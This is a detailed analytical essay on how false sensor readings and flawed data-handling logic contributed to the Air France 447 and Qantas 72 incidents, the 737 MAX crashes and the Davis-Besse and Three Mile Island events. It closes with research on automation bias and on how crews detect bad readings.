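The final recorded values show why the pitch display did not reveal the stall. The nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, as it normally would be in a steep climb, but the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots. If we ignore the wind, its path sloped down at 45 degrees, so the angle of attack was about 61 degrees, the sum of the two angles. A pilot could have inferred the stall by combining the pitch with the rate of descent, but no display on the A330 combined them or showed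 the angle of attack.

Ice corrupted the airspeed readings for about a minute, but the impact came more than three and a half minutes after the continuous stall warning began. For roughly 35 seconds before the captain returned, all three readings were correct and the stall warning was sounding. The loss of speed data explains why the crew were flying by hand at high altitude, without stall protection and with good reason to doubt their instruments, but it cannot by itself explain why they did not recognise the stall.

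The recovery of the speed data may have added to the confusion. An arrow on the speed display predicted the aircraft's speed ten seconds ahead. When a probe cleared, the displayed speed jumped from a false low value to the true one, and the arrow showed the jump as acceleration. Around the time the stall warning began, it probably indicated that the aircraft was speeding up. The BEA lists this among several signs that could have convinced the flying pilot that he was going too fast. Less than a minute later he said, "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

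### The stall warning and the 60-knot rule

The stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to be reliable. The designers therefore programmed the computers to treat all three angles as invalid whenever all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, mainly to prevent false warnings. The rule is reasonable, because an A330 moving that slowly is normally on the ground.

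The rule used measured speed as a proxy for airflow, and the proxy failed in the stall. Again ignoring the wind, the last recorded values imply that the aircraft was moving through the air at about 150 knots, fast enough for the sensors to work. But when its probes pointed too far away from the airflow, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, and the computers discarded angle-of-attack readings that were extreme but real.

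At 2:11:45 the warning stopped, after 54 seconds. From then on it behaved as follows:

1. While the nose stayed high, the measured speeds were below 60 knots, the angles counted as invalid, and the warning was silent.
2. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speeds rose above 60 knots. The angles became valid again. They were still above 35 degrees, far beyond the threshold, so the warning sounded.
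3. When he pulled back, the measured speeds fell and the warning stopped.

A pilot who judged his actions by the stall warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused a stall and raising it ended the stall. The warning came back ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice the pilot flying pulled back on the stick in response.

This probably did not change the outcome. The BEA judged that by that point only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered the aircraft. The rule probably did the most harm to the captain's understanding, because the warning stopped within seconds of his return and then came and went while he was trying to work out what was wrong. The rule also cannot explain why neither co-pilot mentioned the warning during the preceding 54 seconds, when it worked as intended.

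An earlier interruption of the stall warning has received less attention and may have mattered more. The warning's threshold depends on the Mach number, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack when it flies faster. At Mach 0.8 the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle. When ice made all three Mach numbers falsely low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, a value suited to slow flight. The warning sounded for about a second at 2:10:10 and for less than half a second at 2:10:13. According to the BEA's reconstruction, it should have continued for two more seconds and then sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. The monitoring pilot heard the fragments and asked "What is that?" The aircraft had not yet stalled, and lowering the nose would have been enough to prevent a stall.

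### Guidance bars that came back by themselves

The flight director draws two green bars in the middle of each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows where to put the nose, and the vertical bar shows how far to bank. A pilot follows them by keeping the aircraft symbol where they cross. The computers need at least two valid air data units to calculate the bars. When fewer than two are valid, the bars vanish but the flight director stays on. The bars return about a second after two units become valid again, whereas the autopilot and automatic thrust do not return until a pilot presses a button. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching off the flight director, which this crew did not do.

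The bars disappeared at 2:10:08 and came back four times in the next minute. Before the failure they had guided the pilot to hold 35,000 feet. When they reappeared at 2:10:26 they were in a different mode, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute. The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate because the pilot was pulling back on the stick, so the unplanned climb had become the target. From 2:10:42 the target was 1,400 feet a minute. Only a line of small text at the top of the display showed the change of mode, and neither pilot called it out.

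The flight director bars were displayed longest from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, during almost all of the continuous stall warning. The pilot needed to lower the nose in response to the warning, but the horizontal bar at first indicated that he should raise it slightly. The BEA thought the bars could have led him to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up. The airline's procedure for a stall warning just after take-off used the same figure, and he may have remembered it but not that it applied only near the ground.

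The earlier disappearances made the bars more believable, because a pilot who knows that they vanish when the data are bad will tend to trust them when they return. By 2:10:47 the captain's and first officer's speeds were correct, as the bars' return implied. The bars were misleading because their target no longer had anything to do with the crew's plan for the flight.

It is uncertain how far the pilot followed the bars. During the stall warning, the aircraft symbol stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it, as expected if he was trying to follow it. But no recorder shows where a pilot is looking. The bars cannot explain his first pull, since they were still guiding him to hold his altitude. Their most likely contribution was to make the climb look correct once he had started it.

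### The dispute over causes

The BEA describes the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the temporary disagreement between the airspeeds, probably caused by ice crystals. The other five concern the crew:

- control inputs that destabilised the flight path
- the failure to connect the lost speeds with the procedure
- the monitoring pilot's late recognition of the deviation, and the flying pilot's insufficient correction
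- the failure to identify the approaching stall or react to it at once
- the failure to diagnose the stall itself

On its own, the list seems to support those who blame the pilots, as does other evidence. The simulation suggests that the aircraft would have stayed close to its altitude if the flying pilot had done almost nothing, and the crews in similar incidents had kept control. Airbus has argued that the crew behaved erratically and made poor decisions. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes aviation safety, is gentler in its retelling of the BEA report, writing that the pilot raised the nose "inadvertently" while levelling the wings. The BEA itself did not determine whether he meant to climb, which he had wanted to do before the failure.

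However, the BEA's analysis of why these events happened is much more critical of the equipment and the training. Its investigators concluded that other crews would probably also have neglected the procedure and dismissed the first brief stall warnings, because other crews already had. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but that exercise had none of the warning messages that filled the screen on the night of the accident. The co-pilots' practice with stall warnings had been at low altitude, and they had known the warning was coming.

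The strongest evidence against the companies predates the flight. Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents on A330s and the closely related A340s in which water or ice may have blocked at least two probes in cruise. Nine of these occurred in 2008. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed, and it kept the failure rated "major", the second lowest of four categories. That rating assumed that crews were trained in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The European Aviation Safety Agency agreed with the rating. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, it wrote that airlines need not be forced to replace the probes.

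This reasoning was weak because it relied on the procedure, and the BEA found no sign that the crews in 13 earlier events had applied it. Airbus and the regulators treated the procedure as a safeguard, and because those flights had ended safely, nobody had asked whether it was working.

French courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally liable for the crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but the companies later stood trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted both in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but then appealed against the acquittal.

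On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the court found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor problem was and had failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for such an emergency and to inform them adequately. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. The court did not rule out that they had made errors, but she said that "nothing can be held against them". The French pilots' union, the SNPL, welcomed the judgment and said in its statement, *Crash du vol AF447*, that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error.

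The BEA's list and the conviction conflict less than the public argument suggests, because they answer different questions. The accident required both the ice, which started the emergency, and the sustained pull on the sidestick, without which the aircraft would probably have flown on. The courts had to decide whether the pilots' actions broke the link between the companies' faults and the deaths. The appeal court's conclusion that they did not is persuasive, because Airbus's safety rating relied on crews responding correctly to a sudden and confusing failure, and so needed to cover the risk that they would not. But "solely and entirely responsible" is a finding about guilt. It would be wrong as a description of how the accident happened, because it leaves out the inputs that stalled the aircraft.

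On the day of the judgment, Airbus said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus asks for a review of the legal questions, so the appeal is unlikely to settle how much the displays contributed to the crew's mistakes.

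## Wrong readings marked as valid: Qantas 72

The computers on Air France 447 detected that the airspeed readings were wrong and stopped using them. Eight months earlier, the same type of computer on another A330, Qantas 72, had accepted false angle-of-attack data and twice pushed the aircraft's nose down.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:42 local time, in clear and smooth air, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts undone, and the dive threw almost everyone without a fastened belt against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew landed at Learmonth, on the Western Australian coast, 50 minutes after the first dive. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counted at least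 119 injured people, 12 of them seriously. The true figure may be higher, because a year after the accident the ATSB had no information on the condition of 135 passengers.

### Three air data units and three flight control computers

Each of the aircraft's three air data units had two halves that shared a processor. The air data half calculated speed, altitude and angle of attack from sensors on the outside of the aircraft. The inertial half used motion sensors to calculate position, ground speed and the direction the nose pointed. Each unit had its own angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that lined up with the passing air. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right.

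All three units sent their data to each of three primary flight control computers. One computer, acting as master, calculated how far to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The sidesticks had no mechanical link to the elevators, so the pilots' commands also went through the computers.

Each computer had two channels that made the same calculation separately, and it stopped performing a task if their results differed for too long. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, so both were unlikely to contain the same programming mistake. But both teams worked from the same specification, so using separate teams gave little protection against a mistake in the specification.

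### An altitude labelled as an angle

At 12:40:26, two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 began sending false values. It sent each value as a string of 32 bits. Eight bits formed a label that identified the quantity, 19 held the value, two held the validity flag and two identified the source or destination. The last, the parity bit, let a receiver check whether the string had changed on the way.

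The label determines what the value bits mean. In an altitude message, one of those bits is worth 32,768 feet, and each bit below it is worth half as much as the one above. In an angle-of-attack message, the same bit is worth 45 degrees, and the values again halve from bit to bit. The aircraft's altitude breaks down into bits as follows:

37,000 feet = 32,768 + 4,096 + 128 + 8

The bit worth 4,096 feet is three places below the one worth 32,768. With an angle-of-attack label, it is therefore worth 45 ÷ 8 = 5.625 degrees. The two smallest bits add less than 0.2 degrees, and the flight data recorder did not store them for this quantity. An altitude of 37,000 feet with the wrong label would therefore appear on the recorder as:

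45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees

The recorder repeatedly stored this exact value, although the true angle was about 2 degrees. An A330 normally flies at angles between 1 and 10 degrees.

The match could be a coincidence, but the ATSB found better evidence in the Mach numbers. In 88 per cent of the false Mach values, the bits exactly matched those of the altitude at that moment, even as the aircraft descended. The false angles matched the altitude less well, since some later ones repeated an old value after the altitude had changed. The investigators concluded that the processor had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, though they never identified what triggered this. Altitude was a likely value to be mislabelled because the unit sent four versions of it, each 16 times a second.

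The unit flagged almost all its inertial data as invalid, and the crew received a fault message about its inertial half. But it marked the false angles of attack as valid, and the crew received no message about the air data half. This may be partly because the inertial half built each value on earlier ones, so its errors persisted and grew. The ground speed it reported, for example, climbed to 1,000 knots and stayed there. The air data half calculated each angle afresh, so its output was correct between the false values, each of which lasted less than a second.

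### How the false angle passed the comparison

For most quantities, the flight control computers used the median of the three units' values. That would have worked here, since the median of 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 degrees is 2.3. But Airbus had a good reason not to use the median for angle of attack. Sensors 2 and 3 were on the same side, so a sideslip could make both wrong at once, and they would outvote a correct sensor 1. Two iced probes outvoted a correct one in much the same way on Air France 447.

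The designers had met this problem during a test flight of the A340, the A330's four-engined sister, in December 1991. The computers were then using rules carried over from the smaller A320, and they rejected sensor 1 although it was correct. Airbus replaced the rules with these:

1. In normal use, the computer averages sensors 1 and 2 and limits how fast the result can change.
2. If either sensor differs too much from the median of all three, the computer holds the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
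3. If the difference lasts more than one second, the computer rejects that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
4. After 1.2 seconds, the computer takes the current average once, without comparing it with the median or limiting the change, and then returns to normal use.

The designers had reasons for accepting an unchecked value. They considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could use an old angle during a rapid manoeuvre, so the computer had to take a fresh value before it could start another hold. The fresh value also seemed safe, because the computer would reject a unit whose sensor stayed wrong for one second, and a briefer error would be over before the hold ended. The rules failed only if a false value disappeared within a second and another was present when the hold ended.

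The ATSB reports that an Airbus simulation reproduced the first dive from the recorded angles. The recorder stored each angle only once a second, so the exact timing comes from the simulation.

| Time since the first false value began | Angle from unit 1 | Angle from unit 2 | Angle the computer used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Normal average |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Unit 1 deviates and the hold begins |
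| Less than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | The false value ends too soon for the computer to reject unit 1 |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | The hold ends and the computer accepts the average unchecked |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling from 26° | The false value ends, but the angle can return only gradually |

Two protective features made matters worse. The limit on sudden changes, which normally filtered out false jumps, slowed the return to the true angle. The computers would have switched off their stall protection above 30 degrees, but averaging the false 50.6 with 2.3 gave about 26, which they accepted.

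The elevators moved 10 degrees nose-down. Stall protection accounted for 4 degrees, and a function that counteracts the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed accounted for the other 6. The captain pulled back on his sidestick about a second after the dive began, but his commands had no effect until the computer's angle fell below the threshold, which took about 1.8 seconds in all. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could begin climbing back to 37,000 feet.

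The two channels of computer 1 had sampled the data at slightly different moments, so their results briefly differed and control of the elevators passed to computer 2, which used the same rules and the same faulty input. The second dive came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first, and this time the captain's stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. Reproducing this dive in the simulation took at least four false values and two holds. During the dive, the accumulated faults switched the flight controls to alternate law, which has no stall protection, and the elevators moved only about half as far as in the first dive.

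The recorder stored more than 40 false angle-of-attack readings during the flight, but only two groups of them came at the intervals needed to cause a dive.

### A captain who did not believe his display

At Three Mile Island and on Air France 447, false indications contributed to the accidents by affecting what people believed. The Qantas captain was not deceived, because he saw the speed and altitude on his display fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. He flew by those instead, but this did not prevent the dives because the computers acted directly on unit 1's data.

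The crew struggled mostly with spurious warnings. In the two minutes before the first dive, the cockpit voice recorder captured at least 22 caution chimes, 10 stall warnings and 7 overspeed warnings. Stall warnings normally mean that an aircraft is flying too slowly and overspeed warnings that it is flying too fast, so the combination was a sign of bad data. The false angle-of-attack readings had caused the stall warnings. The overspeed warnings depended on a single bit in one of unit 1's status messages, and that message probably also contained bits from another quantity. The unit also reported faults in the satellite navigation receivers and the sensor heaters, which had none.

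None of the messages before the first dive were about the flight controls. Several later ones were about the flight control computers, which were working as designed. The crew reset computer 3 and later switched it off on the advice of Qantas engineers in Sydney, but the warnings continued. The engineers had noticed that the fault messages had unit 1 in common, but they did not recommend switching it off.

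The first message about unit 1's air data half appeared at 13:13, half an hour after the first dive. It came from unit 3, and unit 1's air data fault light stayed off. A pilot could have stopped the false data by switching off the unit's air data half, but no message before the first dive called for it. The crew left the unit on until they landed. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that more sceptical pilots could have prevented the first dive.

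### Why the built-in tests found nothing

The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had estimated that the unit's built-in tests would detect 93.5 per cent of all its failures and 98.5 per cent of those in its processor module. However, the tests had a gap at the step where the unit joined values to labels.

One test checked that each value was within a possible range. It should have invalidated any Mach number above 1, yet the unit sent two false values of 1.016 marked as valid. The test was working, because it correctly set the airspeed to zero after landing, once the aircraft had slowed below 30 knots. The false values must therefore have arisen after the range check.

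Later tests could not catch these mismatches between value and label. The unit added the parity bit after joining the two, so a receiver could confirm only that the wrong combination had arrived unchanged. Another test sent a dummy pattern of ones and zeros through the output circuits and read it back. This could reveal a broken transmitter, but it did not check the real flight data.

The unit also had a test that compared the angle of attack with the pitch of the nose in level flight, where the two should nearly agree. But that test needed inertial data, which the unit had already marked as invalid. Even if the test had run and failed, it would have produced only a maintenance message that pilots do not see. The units compared their angles of attack with one another only during take-off.

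The fault also damaged the unit's own record, which might have explained it. The unit's memory contained no fault messages from the flight and was missing some routine entries. Switching the power off and on restored normal operation, so extensive testing afterwards found nothing wrong. The same unit had behaved the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, without causing a dive, and then served for two more years without a reported problem.

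### Why the safety assessment missed the flaw

The ATSB found that Airbus had foreseen this kind of pitch-down but not the way it happened. The safety assessment of the flight controls, completed in November 1992 and more than 2,000 pages long, included a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and rated it "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The only way it identified for false angles to cause such a command was for two air data units to fail together. Airbus had considered spikes (brief false values) from a single unit and concluded that its rules could handle them.

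That conclusion relied partly on knowledge of how the units failed. Northrop Grumman's failure analysis did not mention frequent false values. It did include "indeterminate output", a category that could cover them but was too broad to give Airbus's engineers a particular pattern to test. Airbus knew from experience that false angles occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight.

Peer reviews and simulations had the same limitation. Engineers could not run every possible sequence of inputs, so they tested the new rules against the problem from the test flight and failures they already knew about. Outside reviewers were unlikely to catch what these tests missed. The European regulator told investigators that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at a change of this kind.

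According to the ATSB, engineers would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically worked through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. It could not establish how far Airbus had done this. Such an analysis would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but the 1991 change affected only a small part of one, so the criticism is fair even allowing for hindsight. The reviewers only needed to ask what would happen if a false value returned just as the hold ended, which did not require predicting that an altitude would be given the wrong label.

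### One event in 28 million hours

This was the only known dive caused by the flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The certification rules allowed a hazardous failure no more than once in 10 million hours, and the ATSB concluded that the aircraft had met this standard. Airbus had set a stricter target of less than once in a billion hours. At one failure per billion hours, the chance of a failure in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent, so the target was probably too optimistic.

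One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual statistical method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about one event in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million. The upper end of that range would also exceed the official limit. Many of the hours are also weak evidence about this combination of faults, because by the end of 2008 only about 44 per cent of the fleet carried this model of air data unit.

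The safety record reflects how often the dangerous input occurred, so it doesn't show how well the computers handled it. The flaw was in the algorithm throughout those years of safe flying, but hardly any flights produced the input that exposed it. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

The ATSB knew of three such failures in the air data units in 128 million hours of operation, an average of one in about 43 million. But two of the three occurred in the same unit, out of more than 8,000. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of at least two of the three failures sharing a unit would have been about 1 in 2,700. Some units were evidently more vulnerable than others, and the ATSB attributed this to a hardware weakness that probably affected only a few. The average therefore greatly understates the risk on an aircraft carrying a vulnerable unit.

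There may also have been more than three cases, because Northrop Grumman usually heard about a problem only when an airline returned the unit, and an airline had little reason to return one that worked again after a restart. The investigators searched Qantas's records, including 116 other fault reports from 2003 to 2008, and found no further cases, but they could not do the same for every airline that used the unit.

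### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler weakness with far worse consequences. It had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one on any given flight, without checking it against the other. If that sensor showed a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. A false angle also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

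As on Qantas 72, the flight computers acted on a false angle-of-attack reading whether or not the pilots believed it. But the Airbus's nose-down command ended within seconds, while MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it, and its effects could build up. It therefore mattered more that the crews understood what was happening. Pilots could stop MCAS with two cut-out switches, as another Lion Air crew had done on the same aircraft the day before it crashed. However, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the faulty sensor also produced a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds.

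In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration required new software before the aircraft could return to service. The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and keeps its commands weak enough for a pilot to overcome by pulling on the control column. If both sensors are wrong by a similar amount, the comparison gives no protection and these limits are the remaining safeguard.

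## Why some crews noticed a false reading and others did not

The captain of Qantas 72 knew his display was wrong because the instruments around it stayed steady. Other crews had less evidence that a reading was false. Some of them still kept their plant or aircraft safe, while others with nearly the same equipment did not. In 1977, a crew in Ohio diagnosed a stuck relief valve in about 20 minutes, whereas the same kind of fault at Three Mile Island caused a leak that lasted more than two hours. Before the Air France 447 crash, at least 13 crews of A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise and kept control.

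### Twenty minutes at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant near Toledo had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor nearly identical to TMI-2's. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a blog post on events at both plants, Davis-Besse was still working up to full power for the first time. NRC records show that on the evening of 24 September 1977 the reactor was producing 263 megawatts of heat, 9.5 per cent of full power, and the plant was generating no electricity.

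At 9:34 p.m., a false signal in a safety system closed a valve and cut off feedwater to one of the steam generators. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve (PORV) opened and stayed open. A later NRC study of accident precursors attributes this to a missing relay in the valve's control circuit. As steam escaped, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators shut off the high-pressure injection because they feared filling the loop completely.

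Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that five licensed operators took part in this decision or went along with it. Babcock & Wilcox had trained them, and an operator who let the injection pumps fill the pressurizer would have failed the company's certification exam. The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI nevertheless found that the Davis-Besse crew had "improperly interfered" with the injection. The NRC's regional office also objected when the plant's own report on the event did not call the action an error. The report's main writer had been in the control room and thought the crew had done the right thing.

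The commission was right that shutting off the injection made the leak more dangerous. But five trained people agreed on this mistake, and another crew repeated it 18 months later, so their training is a better explanation than carelessness.

Over about 21 minutes, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi. Derivan recalls that about 300 of the control room's 800 alarms were flashing within five minutes. He began to wonder why the pressure had stopped falling, but other problems kept interrupting him, and he did not consider the pressure and the level together until later.

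As at Three Mile Island, boiling in the reactor was pushing water into the pressurizer, and the steam kept the pressure from falling further. Overfilling a closed loop would have raised both the level and the pressure. A full pressurizer with a low, steady pressure therefore meant that the reactor's water was boiling, which suggested a leak.

The crew closed the block valve and stopped the leak. Derivan writes that even after they understood why the level was so high, they were reluctant to restart the injection because the level reading still seemed to rule it out. The main coolant pumps had run briefly in poor conditions, and engineers needed about two days of tests to show that they were undamaged.

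### What differed at Three Mile Island

The most obvious difference was the amount of heat in the core. TMI-2 had been running at nearly full power. If each core gave off 6 per cent of its earlier output just after shutdown, TMI-2's produced about 160 MW and Davis-Besse's about 16 MW. Davis-Besse's probably produced even less than that, because its fuel was almost new and had built up less radioactive material.

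Low power made the event less dangerous, but it was probably not what saved the plant. The core at TMI-2 did not begin to heat up until at least 1 hour 45 minutes into the accident, so its crew would almost certainly have prevented the damage too if they had closed the block valve and restored the injection after 20 minutes. Low power would have mattered more if Derivan had needed two hours to do the same.

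Derivan needed only 20 minutes, and in replies to readers he attributes this mostly to his circumstances. There was a lull in which he could think. He stayed back from the control panels, where he could see the whole room, while his operators dealt with smaller problems. His boss took over one of the panels, which gave the crew an extra pair of hands. Based on the published timeline, he believes the crew at TMI-2 hardly had a break.

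He also thinks inexperience helped him. This was his first emergency shutdown at a commercial plant, so he expected the reactor to behave as his training had taught him, and he became suspicious when it did not. The operators at TMI-2 had more habits to overcome. For example, they had often seen a hot drain pipe below the PORV and had learned to disregard it.

Derivan is not a neutral witness. He wrote more than 35 years after the event to defend the TMI-2 operators against a charge he had also faced. The NRC's figures support his account of the pressure, but nobody can check what he was thinking at the time. Comparing two crews also cannot separate the effect of the lull from that of the extra help or the lack of habits. Luck played some part, since nobody had planned for the lull. According to the NRC's precursor study, such a sequence could lead to severe core damage only if the operators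 also failed to close the block valve, which the TMI-2 crew left open for too long.

### Thirteen flights with false airspeeds

After the loss of Air France 447, the BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or A340 had shown false airspeeds in cruise. Investigators chose these cases, from five airlines, because crew reports and recorded data were available. All 13 aircraft were flying in cloud between 34,000 and 39,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds.

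The investigators found no sign in the recordings or the crews' accounts that any of the 13 had used even part of the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The flight directors reappeared on the displays, so no crew had switched them off. No crew tried to set the nose at 5 degrees, and where the automatic thrust control had disconnected, the engines often stayed at their last setting for some time. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and two of those thought the angle-of-attack sensors were giving conflicting readings.

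All 13 aircraft nevertheless stayed within their safe range of speeds and angles. Their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents, one of 3,500 feet. The pilots concentrated on flying the aircraft and either held the nose near its cruise position or descended to gain a safety margin. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and all five deliberate descents followed a stall warning.

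These crews therefore differed from the pilots of Air France 447 mainly in what they did with the stick, not in how well they diagnosed the fault. The Air France pilots had said within about 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. An A330 in cruise will stay close to its altitude for a while if nobody disturbs it, so a crew could survive a minute of false airspeed without understanding it.

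A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 resembled the Air France 447 accident much more closely. The BEA left it out of the 13 because it had no crew report. At 36,000 feet ice blocked at least two of the probes, and when the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. But each time the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard. For four minutes the forces on board swung between almost twice normal gravity and slightly negative gravity, which could lift a loose object to the ceiling, yet the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The crew made the same first mistake as the pilot of Air France 447, but they recovered because they acted on the stall warning, which was correct.

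Other crews were less inclined to believe the stall warning. The BEA also compared statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Many had found the warning surprising and inconsistent with the situation. Some found it hard to choose a procedure among so many messages. Others passed over the right procedure because its title referred to "unreliable" airspeed, and they had no doubt that their speeds were wrong.

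Thirteen safe outcomes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If one crew in five normally lost control in such an event, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that 13 crews in a row kept control (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05). The 13 events were also not a random sample, so the true risk could lie outside any range calculated from them.

### Reasonable trust, automation bias and fixation

An operator who believes a false reading has not necessarily made an error of judgment. Trusting an instrument is reasonable if its record and the operator's knowledge of it support that trust, and if the operator would stop trusting the instrument on seeing good evidence against it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that one should generally assume operators act in good faith and judge as well as they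 can with the information they have at the time.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

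*Fixation* means holding on to an explanation after the evidence has turned against it. It can occur without automation, because people can become as attached to their own ideas as to a computer's. The operators at Three Mile Island believed the loop was too full, which was reasonable in the first few minutes but looks much more like fixation half an hour later.

Accident records seldom show which of these was responsible, because they rarely include what an operator looked at or would have accepted as proof, both of which experimenters can control.

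### Experiments with an unreliable helper

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick of NASA, published an experiment on whether automated help makes people less watchful. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events in all.

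Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
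| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. On average they underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. The students who made the most errors tended to feel that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map.

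The students with the aid still did better overall, as the last row of the table shows. Relying on it helped them on most events and hurt them badly on the few where it failed. People who judge an aid by their total score will therefore see little reason to change how they use it.

Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues likewise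 tested pilots trained on highly computerised cockpits, in scenarios where they could make both omission and commission errors.

Doctors working with AI show the same mixture of benefit and harm. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With an AI's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or one or two in every 100 readings, to automation bias, which is too much trust in the AI. Patients as a whole are better off with that result, but the AI did one narrow task, so the figures are a poor guide to how well people check a current AI agent that also explains and reports on its own work.

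The student experiments cannot show how often trained operators make these errors, because the students had practised for only ten minutes and risked nothing by being wrong. Their aid also failed far more often than a certified cockpit system does. Real crews could be more trusting because they almost never see a failure, or more careful because a failure could kill them. The researchers had also guaranteed that the gauges were correct, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 had no such guarantee for any instrument and had to work out which readings were false before they could decide what to trust. The experiments do show that people sometimes follow a wrong instruction when correct information is in front of them, and the engine-fire trials show that training does not remove this tendency.

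### What helped people notice

A second source of information helps only if the fault has not affected it. The Qantas captain had an unaffected source in the standby instruments. On two of the BEA's 13 flights, a crew switched the autopilot back on when two airspeeds agreed but were both wrong. The A330's computers allowed this because they also treated matching speeds as valid. This risked the autopilot flying the aircraft by an airspeed far below the real one.

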